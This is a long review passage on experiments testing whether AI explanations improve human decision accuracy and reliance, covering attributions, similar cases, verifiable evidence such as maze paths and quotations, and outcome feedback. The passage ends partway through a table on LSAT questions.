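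Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied real AI errors. Their 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, predicted either people's incomes or their professions from short biographies. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with AI advice while thinking aloud. Half of the advice came with LIME attributions and half with the two most similar training cases, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases.

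| Task | Alone | Advice with attributions | Advice with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

From what participants said, the researchers identified three ways people came to reject the AI's advice. Some had a strong opinion of their own, like the participant who ignored the AI because they knew that truck drivers can be well paid. Others disagreed with how the model seemed to use a feature, and still others noticed signs that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case.

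The similar cases made such signs easy to see. In 23 decisions, the AI had been wrong about both similar training cases and was also wrong about the new one. Participants answered correctly in 20 of those 23. To notice this warning, they needed the true answers for the training cases, which an attribution doesn't show.

The attributions did contain a weaker sign of error. When the evidence for and against a prediction was nearly balanced, the AI was wrong in 41 of 64 decisions, well above its usual error rate. This suggests that attributions can look different for right and wrong answers. But few participants noticed the pattern, and participants answered correctly in only 9 of those 41 decisions. A low confidence score might have given much the same warning more clearly.

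The attributions may have discouraged people from using their own knowledge. One participant reported scanning the coloured words in a biography instead of reading it, and another complained that the highlights made them "think less". In the similar-cases display, people could easily read the new case and form an opinion before looking at the explanation.

These results come from only 13 people per task. No group received the AI's recommendation without an explanation, so the study shows that similar cases worked better than attributions, but not whether they worked better than advice alone.

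Faithful explanations might also teach people something they can use in later cases. Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss a model that treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review. The link makes sense once one knows that crowd workers wrote the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, since people inventing a stay are less likely to mention details such as a particular street. A reader who works this out has learned something about fake reviews as well as about the model.

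Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI over time, and limit their claim to isolated decisions. In the forward simulation experiments, people showed little lasting learning of this kind. People also need to know the true outcomes to learn when a model will be wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest adding information about outcomes to the explanation, for example by stating that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* recommends explaining how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth, rather than only describing its decision rule.

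### When faithfulness matters

An explanation can let people verify an answer without being faithful to how the AI reached it. Suppose an AI's answer is that 391 is not prime, and its explanation is that 17 × 23 = 391. The AI may have guessed the answer from similar numbers in its training data and found the factors afterwards. The explanation would then be unfaithful, but anyone could multiply the factors and confirm the answer. Fok and Weld point out that people do something similar when they solve a problem by intuition and then justify the answer with slower reasoning.

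Faithfulness matters more when the explanation is supposed to expose a fault in the model. A highlight outside the lung is a reason for doubt only if the model used that part of the scan. If the attribution method highlighted it by mistake, the doctor may reject a sound diagnosis. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found this kind of mistake in saliency maps, which highlighted misleading tags even for models that did not rely on them.

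Better attribution methods could therefore reduce false alarms and reveal more of the faults that have visible signs. They would not help with the film review, because even a perfectly faithful highlight would show a positive sentence. They also would not distinguish the borrowers who default from those who repay.

### How Fok and Weld classified past studies

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies, each for a single task. For each result, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the people and the AI achieved complementary performance.

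| Explanation | Complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without the explanation | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enables verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not enable verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If someone had assigned the five "enables verification" labels at random, the chance of all five falling among the eight results with complementary performance would be about 1 in 2,100. But Fok and Weld knew the results when they developed the theory, and they report no written criteria for classifying the explanations, no second rater and no attempt to hide the results from whoever classified them. The table therefore shows that the theory can account for past results, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

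Some of Fok and Weld's classifications are debatable. Two studies asked people multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave them written rationales. Fok and Weld classify the rationales as unverifiable in the study by Parrish and colleagues, which found no complementary performance, and as verifiable in the one by Bowman and colleagues, which did find it. The rationales in Bowman's study were interactive, which could be a real difference, because follow-up questions may bring out evidence that a fixed argument omits. But someone who did not know the results might have put both studies in the same category. Fok and Weld also classify rationales for the LSAT's logic questions as unverifiable, although elsewhere they list mathematical problems and puzzles among the tasks with demonstrable solutions.

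The table omits the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, although Fok and Weld cite it as evidence that explanations can sometimes reveal errors and lead to complementary performance. The study is hard to classify because showing the true answers for two similar people doesn't establish a third person's income, and copying the most similar person's answer would be right only 63% of the time. If this display doesn't enable verification, the study looks like an exception to the theory. If it does, "verification" includes fairly weak evidence, and some of the other displays in the table might qualify too.

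The tasks also differ, so the table cannot show how much of the difference in results is due to the explanations. Four of the five verifiable results come from question answering and the fifth from mazes, whereas many of the others concern uncertain outcomes such as rearrest or loan repayment. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the task the same and varying only how easily people can check the explanation. They could first measure how quickly and accurately people judge recommendations using each version, then predict which versions will lead to complementary performance in a new experiment. The three-exit maze would suit this test because Fok and Weld have already published their predictions for it.

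## What explanations did to accuracy and reliance

Haag's meta-analysis averages the results of experiments from 27 articles about tasks in which each decision is either right or wrong. People who received AI advice with an explanation did much better than people who received no advice, but only slightly better than people who received advice without an explanation.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
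|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

### What the averages mean

The tasks differ in difficulty, so Haag expresses every result in standard deviations instead of percentage points:

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

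The standard deviation measures how far individual participants typically are from their group's average. If it is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 equals about 5 points and an effect of 0.09 about one point. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with explained advice would be the more accurate of the two about 64% of the time with an effect of 0.52, and about 53% of the time with an effect of 0.09.

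An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, but the experiments described below had roughly 60 to 230. With 100 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger. A single experiment that finds no benefit, or a moderate one, therefore does not contradict the average.

The average may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias using a standard checklist of questions, such as whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.28 in experiments at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure is not significantly different from zero (interval −0.04 to 0.14). Leaving out only the high-risk experiments lowers the overall average to 0.07, which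 is not significant either. An earlier synthesis of nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions.

The type of explanation made no significant difference:

| Explanation added to the advice | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions, including heatmaps | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
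| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only attributions have an effect significantly above zero, but they may not be the best choice, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are so wide that either could be more helpful than attributions, or harmful. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it suits the task, which its type alone does not determine.

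The results varied more than chance would predict, but five unusual results accounted for most of the extra variation. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the rest were fairly consistent, which makes it less likely that large benefits in some experiments cancelled out large harms in others.

Too few studies reported the details Haag needed to test whether the effect depends on the AI's accuracy. This is a serious gap because people can raise their scores just by agreeing more often with a very accurate AI.

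### Fake reviews and a much better AI

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an early experiment with AI explanations, in which crowd workers each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 workers. The AI was a linear model that classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Some workers saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights, without showing which answer they supported. Another group saw the genuine review and the fake review most similar to the one they were judging.

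| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Recommendation | 61.9% |
| Recommendation and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Recommendation and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Recommendation and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Participants who saw the heatmap without the recommendation did only slightly better than guessing, so the heatmap may help much less than it appears to. Even this small benefit may have come from three practice reviews. One participant noticed that a fake practice review used "my" and "I" many times, and looked for the same pattern in the other reviews.

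The heatmap mainly made people agree with the AI. Participants who saw it followed 78.7% of the recommendations, and those who saw randomly chosen words highlighted followed 73.4%. Both rates were significantly higher than among participants who saw only the recommendation.

With two possible answers, agreement and accuracy together reveal how often people accepted wrong advice. Both figures include the right advice that people accepted. Agreement also includes the wrong advice they accepted, while accuracy includes the wrong advice they rejected. If e is the AI's error rate and b is the share of wrong advice that people accepted, then

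agreement − accuracy = e × (2b − 1)

The heatmap group followed the AI on 78.7% of reviews and scored 72.5%. Since the AI was wrong on 13% of reviews, these figures imply that participants accepted about 74% of its wrong advice and about 79% of its right advice. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78.7% of reviews would have scored 71.2%, so participants gained little more than one point from telling right advice from wrong. In all five conditions where Lai and Tan made this comparison, people followed right advice more often than wrong advice, but the difference was statistically significant only in the conditions with the accuracy statement and with random highlights.

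The participants also made poor use of information about the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan told some groups, falsely, that the AI was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even the group told 50%, which is no better than chance, followed the AI more often than people given no figure. Adding that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed this effect. Knowing an AI's overall accuracy can in principle help people decide when to use their own judgment, but these participants seem to have responded more to seeing a number than to how high it was.

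### When the AI is no better than the person

Blindly agreeing with the AI raises a person's accuracy much less when the two are equally accurate. Bansal and colleagues created this situation for 1,626 participants, with about 100 in each condition, on three tasks: beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission (LSAT) questions.

On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, but no explanation, reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer reached 88%. Individual scores varied little, with standard deviations of 5 to 6 points, so the highlights are unlikely to have improved accuracy by much more than one point.

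On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In the review tasks, the AI was right on 42 of the 50 cases, so a one-point gain on those 42 would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight, and neither change would show in the overall accuracy.

The LSAT experiment used written rationales. For each correct answer, one of the researchers condensed the explanation in a preparation book to at most two sentences. The book gave no arguments for the wrong answers, so the researchers wrote some in the same style. Participants could then see an argument for whatever answer the AI recommended. Seeing the AI's advice and confidence score improved accuracy by about 20% compared with working unaided, but adding the rationales did not significantly improve it further.

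Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. One always highlighted evidence for both answers. The other, an adaptive version, did so only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold, which was about 89% for the reviews. The adaptive version made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but did not significantly improve accuracy. Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer, and the AI made some of its mistakes with high confidence. The confidence score, which participants without explanations could also see, was a good warning by itself. The AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews below the threshold and 1 of the 25 above it.

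Better highlights, which a researcher had chosen by hand, did not help either and led to about the same accuracy as LIME's on both kinds of review. But on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked adaptive highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the recommendation and confidence score.

The book reviews were an exception. Participants who saw highlights for the AI's recommended answer scored about 5 points higher on reviews the AI got wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working without the AI had judged these reviews correctly, so its mistakes were obvious. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

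### Similar cases and counterfactuals

A 2022 experiment by Taesiri and colleagues used nearest neighbours to explain image classifications. Fok and Weld report that people given these explanations achieved complementary performance, meaning they did better than either people or the AI alone. As with the beer reviews, so did people given only the recommendation and a confidence score, so complementary performance is not enough to show that the explanations were responsible. Fok and Weld also cite the experiment as evidence that explanations can sometimes reveal an AI's errors. Both descriptions can be true, since an explanation may expose some errors without improving much on a confidence score.

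There is little evidence on how counterfactuals affect accuracy, but people rate them favourably. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on medical images, describes an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. Those who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw LIME or another attribution method. Such ratings are weak evidence of better decisions, as the hand-picked highlights on the beer reviews showed.

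### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians know far more about their task than most crowd workers do, so they should spot a bad explanation more easily. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether this expertise protects them from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. For each patient with acute respiratory failure, the clinicians read the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results and looked at a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

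The clinicians first judged two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy from the cases without AI, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

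| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions did much more harm than the standard ones did good, and the explanations did not reliably prevent that harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Researchers had hoped that an explanation would make a doctor suspicious in a similar case, where a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. The explanations may have failed here because highlighting a bone does not show that the model used its density.

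The explanations may still have helped a little. Clinicians who saw them did 2.3 points better with the biased model than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations could therefore have recovered more than half of the 11.3 points lost, or slightly reduced accuracy. The 1.5-point advantage with the standard model could also easily be due to chance.

Other studies of clinicians mostly found similar results. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the map always came last, practice may have contributed to the extra 0.8 percentage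 points.

The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a more positive result from an experiment that deliberately included both correct and incorrect AI recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. However, the review also lists this experiment among three that linked reliance on the AI to over-reliance or related biases.

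Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten sonographers estimate gestational age from images in three stages, using a model that explains its estimates with prototypes. They emphasise how much the sonographers varied in trust, reliance and performance.

### Explanations in conversation

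A single chart may fail because it does not answer the person's question. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) let people ask for the explanations they wanted. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on seven of the ten.

The control group saw only the recommendation. A second group could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the applicant's details. Two more groups got the same explanations through a chat with fixed menus. In one of these chats, the replies also referred to the features the participant had considered most important. The last group could type questions freely to an assistant built on GPT-4, which chose an explanation and described it in words.

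The table shows the accuracy and agreement that He and colleagues report. The two columns on accepted advice follow from the formula above, with an error rate of 30%.

| Interface | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 74% | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Menu chat | 67% | 89% | 90% | 87% |
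| Menu chat with the person's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 87% | 93% |

Every interface with explanations increased agreement with the AI, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and no group matched the AI's 70% accuracy. The GPT-4 group accepted wrong advice more often than right advice. When a participant's first answer was correct and the AI's was wrong, the control group kept the correct answer 57% of the time, the dashboard group 29% and the GPT-4 group 11%. These percentages come from at most three wrong recommendations per participant, but the differences between the three groups were statistically significant.

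The explanations also made sessions longer, with averages of 22 minutes in the control group, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the GPT-4 chat. Despite the extra time, the GPT-4 group was worst at naming the model's most important features, as ranked by SHAP.

He and colleagues suggest that participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they believed they understood the AI better than they did. This fits the results, but the study did not measure the illusion directly. GPT-4 is also an old model now. A newer one might describe the explanations more accurately, but it might also be more persuasive when the advice is wrong.

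### Two ways to grade reliance

These experiments grade reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the person followed whichever party was more likely to be right at the time. Suppose an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in one of its rare errors, that is a mistake under outcome grading but a sensible decision under strategy grading.

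Whether an explanation appears to improve reliance can depend on which standard is used. In the fake-review experiment, participants were right 51% of the time alone and the AI was right 87% of the time, so with no other information their best strategy was to accept every recommendation. Judged against that strategy, even the random highlights improved reliance, because they made people follow the AI more often. By the outcome standard, accepting more advice regardless of its quality reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

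Strategy grading requires researchers to decide what a person should have known. If someone knows only the AI's past accuracy and their own, their best strategy is to always follow the more accurate of the two, which rules out complementary performance. Knowing what kind of errors the AI makes allows a better strategy. If an AI rarely gives false alarms but often misses a disease, a doctor can accept its positive results and check only the negative ones. The grade for the clinicians with the biased model depends on whether they should have recognised the highlighted bones as a warning. Outcome grading is easier to apply because it avoids such judgments.

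Neither kind of grading measures the quality of the final answers. The earlier example of an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories shows why. Its two users, whom Fok and Weld call Avery and Blake, accept the AI's category only in the 10% of cases where it is correct. Otherwise they answer for themselves, with 80% and 50% accuracy:

- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%
- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

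Blake's reliance is perfect by the outcome standard, even though Blake gets 45% of the images wrong. Each error counts as appropriate reliance because Blake rejected the AI's wrong category before choosing another wrong one. Fok and Weld therefore recommend overall performance as the main measure. This problem doesn't arise when there are only two possible answers, because anyone who rejects the wrong answer is left with the right one.

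### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

Participants may have failed to benefit from explanations because they had no chance to learn how to use them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, based on a new analysis of 74 studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had collected these studies for their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone, and that explanations did not change this.

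In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without learning whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues compared the results of those 10 studies with the results of the rest.

| Studies | Outcome feedback | Results | Average effect | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
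| All | Yes | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations | No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations | Yes | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

These effects are also in standard deviations, but they compare the person and AI together with whichever was better alone. Haag's 0.09 compares explained advice with unexplained advice, so the figures can't be compared directly. The −0.31 does not mean that explanations did harm. In the fake-review experiment, the heatmap raised people's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the result would still count as a large negative effect here because the heatmap group scored 72.5% and the AI alone scored 87%. The +0.30 likewise does not show that explanations added anything to the advice.

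Feedback could plausibly make explanations more useful. Someone who sees the true outcome after each case might learn which attributions tend to accompany errors, since an attribution alone does not show whether the answer is right. The data fit this idea. Among studies with explanations, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.60, and the evidence favoured a role for feedback by a factor of 21. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

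The estimate is very uncertain, however. The interval for the difference of 0.60 runs from 0 to 0.94, and the interval for explanations with feedback includes negative values. The 24 results for explanations with feedback come from only four studies. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed from the others in ways that also affected performance. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding another study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, and the direction of the results never changed. This makes a single simple confounder less likely, but four studies are too few to rule out a combination of differences.

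In one of the four experiments, by Bansal and colleagues, participants achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, but they did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. All participants were shown the correct answer after every case, whether or not they saw explanations, so feedback is not enough to make an explanation useful, at least over 50 reviews with eight AI errors. The book reviews are more encouraging, because participants there may have learned to distrust the AI after seeing its obvious mistakes.

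Most studies report only average accuracy across all cases, which can hide improvement in later cases. Berger and colleagues examined three datasets that recorded each decision in order. Participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals.

Outside the laboratory, feedback on decisions is often late or missing. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It would be easier to give feedback during training, using past cases with known outcomes.

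To test whether feedback makes explanations more useful, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. They would then compare how much explanations help with and without feedback, using later cases so that people have had time to learn. If feedback increased the benefit by 0.2 standard deviations, they would need nearly 800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

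## Explanations that give a person something to check

Most explanations in advice experiments describe the model, and on average they add little to a recommendation. In a few experiments, people instead saw something they could compare with the problem itself, such as a path through a maze, a quotation from a web page or a comment on each possible answer. People can find errors in these explanations without knowing how the model works.

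### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice: people may accept the AI's answer and risk a mistake because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. On this view, explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because reading them is about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone given a written rationale for an answer about a long passage still has to read the passage to judge the rationale.

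Suppose a person will spend at most 30 seconds on a maze. A small maze takes 10 seconds to solve, so this person will catch the AI's mistakes with or without an explanation. A large maze takes two minutes to solve, but following a path that the AI has drawn takes only 20 seconds, so the person will check the AI's answer if they are shown the path and otherwise accept it. The explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only in the large maze.

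Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that unaided people achieved in pilot studies. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

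The first study had 340 participants and used small (10 × 10 cells), medium (25 × 25) and large (50 × 50) mazes. Among people who saw only the suggestion, over-reliance was higher in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The path made no difference in the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted. It also made no difference in the medium ones, where they had expected a benefit. In the large mazes it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy.

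The other studies varied how much effort checking took and how much people gained from it. Some participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. Other displays made mistakes obvious by ending the path at the wall or turning it blue beyond that point. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and also fell when correct answers earned more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

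These mazes are close to an ideal case for checking. Participants had practised with feedback before the test, and every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw, because a wrong exit cannot have a valid path. Few real tasks guarantee that a wrong answer will come with a flawed explanation.

### Fact-checking with quotations and verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a more realistic task at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether single sentences written by the company's chatbot were accurate, and they could search the web themselves. The researchers trained an AI assistant that checks a sentence in five steps:

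1. It splits the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence about each claim.
3. It selects short quotations, word for word, from the search results.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common verdict as the assistant's answer and the share of outputs giving that verdict as its confidence. On all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time. People were more accurate on these sentences, so it made sense to leave the decision to them. The assistant's reasoning was also especially likely to mislead people in these cases.

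The main experiment had ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences.

| What participants saw | All sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
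| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row, because the assistant was right on 60.5% of the sentences.)

Quotations helped people when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the assistant was right but made people much less accurate when it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, as they did in the earlier experiments with highlighted words.

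Jain and colleagues suggest that evidence may remain useful even when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a sentence says that a bridge opened in 1923, and the assistant finds a page giving the year as 1932 but misreads it and approves the sentence. Someone who sees only the quotation from that page will probably notice the mismatch, but may look less closely if they also see a confident paragraph and the word "Accurate".

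The remaining groups help show which parts of the display mattered. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference (68.7%), so the selection seems to have been useful. A verdict with a confidence score but no evidence made people less accurate when the assistant was wrong. Two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts made no significant difference, and people may have ignored much of this display because it was twice as long as any other.

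The overall benefit of quotations is less certain than it appears in the table. The p-value for the comparison with the unaided group was 0.023, but this was one of nine such comparisons. Quotations also did significantly better than two other displays, the opposing arguments and the verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the rest. There is much stronger evidence that verdicts and reasoning cause harm when they are wrong.

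Every kind of assistance, including quotations, made people slower, and search results alone slowed them the most. People checked more accurately, but they did not save effort, which verification ideally lets them do.

The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly rate for at least 80% accuracy, but the extra pay did not have the effect it had in the mazes. Even with the bonus, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unaided people when the assistant was wrong. Accuracy with the bonus was 72.4% with quotations and 68.9% without assistance, and the difference was no longer significant.

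Jain and colleagues also combined the assistant's verdicts on sentences where it was confident with people's majority votes on the other 280. Accuracy on the full set was 89.3% with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. This is complementary performance, but the 91.3% figure may be too high because some of the people who saw quotations had practised in earlier rounds, and the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

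By a later round, practice had raised unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 74.1% among the same pool of participants, and quotations no longer gave a significant benefit. People who saw the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those who worked alone. Perhaps the practised participants had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the assistant gave them little useful help but its mistakes still misled them.

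### Links, contradictions and documents on the screen

Many chatbots give both an explanation and links to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the two. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. An AI called Theta answered half of each participant's questions correctly. Its answers came with or without a written explanation, and with or without links to three web pages.

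| Added to Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

The explanation made people agree with Theta more often, whether Theta was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, links alone would be better for an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time, and links with an explanation would be better for a more accurate one.

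People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. Participants chose whether to open a link, so part of the difference in accuracy may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

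Some explanations contained a contradiction that readers could find without opening a link. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with Theta in 69.7% of these cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. The contradictions occurred only for certain questions, so differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap.

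In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its level of certainty. Two evidence documents were on the same screen, and participants could click to open them. Some also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

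This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Overall, participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates, so explanations did not noticeably increase over-reliance. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence made people more critical. But every group had the documents, so their effect can't be measured from this study. The rates also can't be compared directly with those in the other experiments, because participants could choose "do more research" instead of committing to an answer.

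Explanations replaced some of the participants' own checking. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. In an earlier small pilot study, which simply asked whether a claim was true, people often did the reverse and read the documents while ignoring the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI's output. People may have little use for the AI's verdict when good evidence is short and already on the screen.

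### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compares explanations on two very different tasks. In the first, 27 students worked on the visual puzzles described earlier. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a heatmap or a written rationale.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
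|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation raised only their confidence, so judging these explanations by how confident people felt would have made them seem effective.

A second experiment assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Unaided students scored 24.6%, and the four groups with AI advice scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Heatmaps, written rationales and the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference compared with the recommendation alone. Students who saw rationales corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences in error correction between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).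 The comparison is rough because the groups also differed in which model advised them and which puzzles the researchers selected.

The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, with another 80 students in four groups. ChatGPT-5 supplied the recommendations, and the researchers again chose questions so that it was right on six of ten.

| Added to the recommendation | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | AI errors corrected |
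|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
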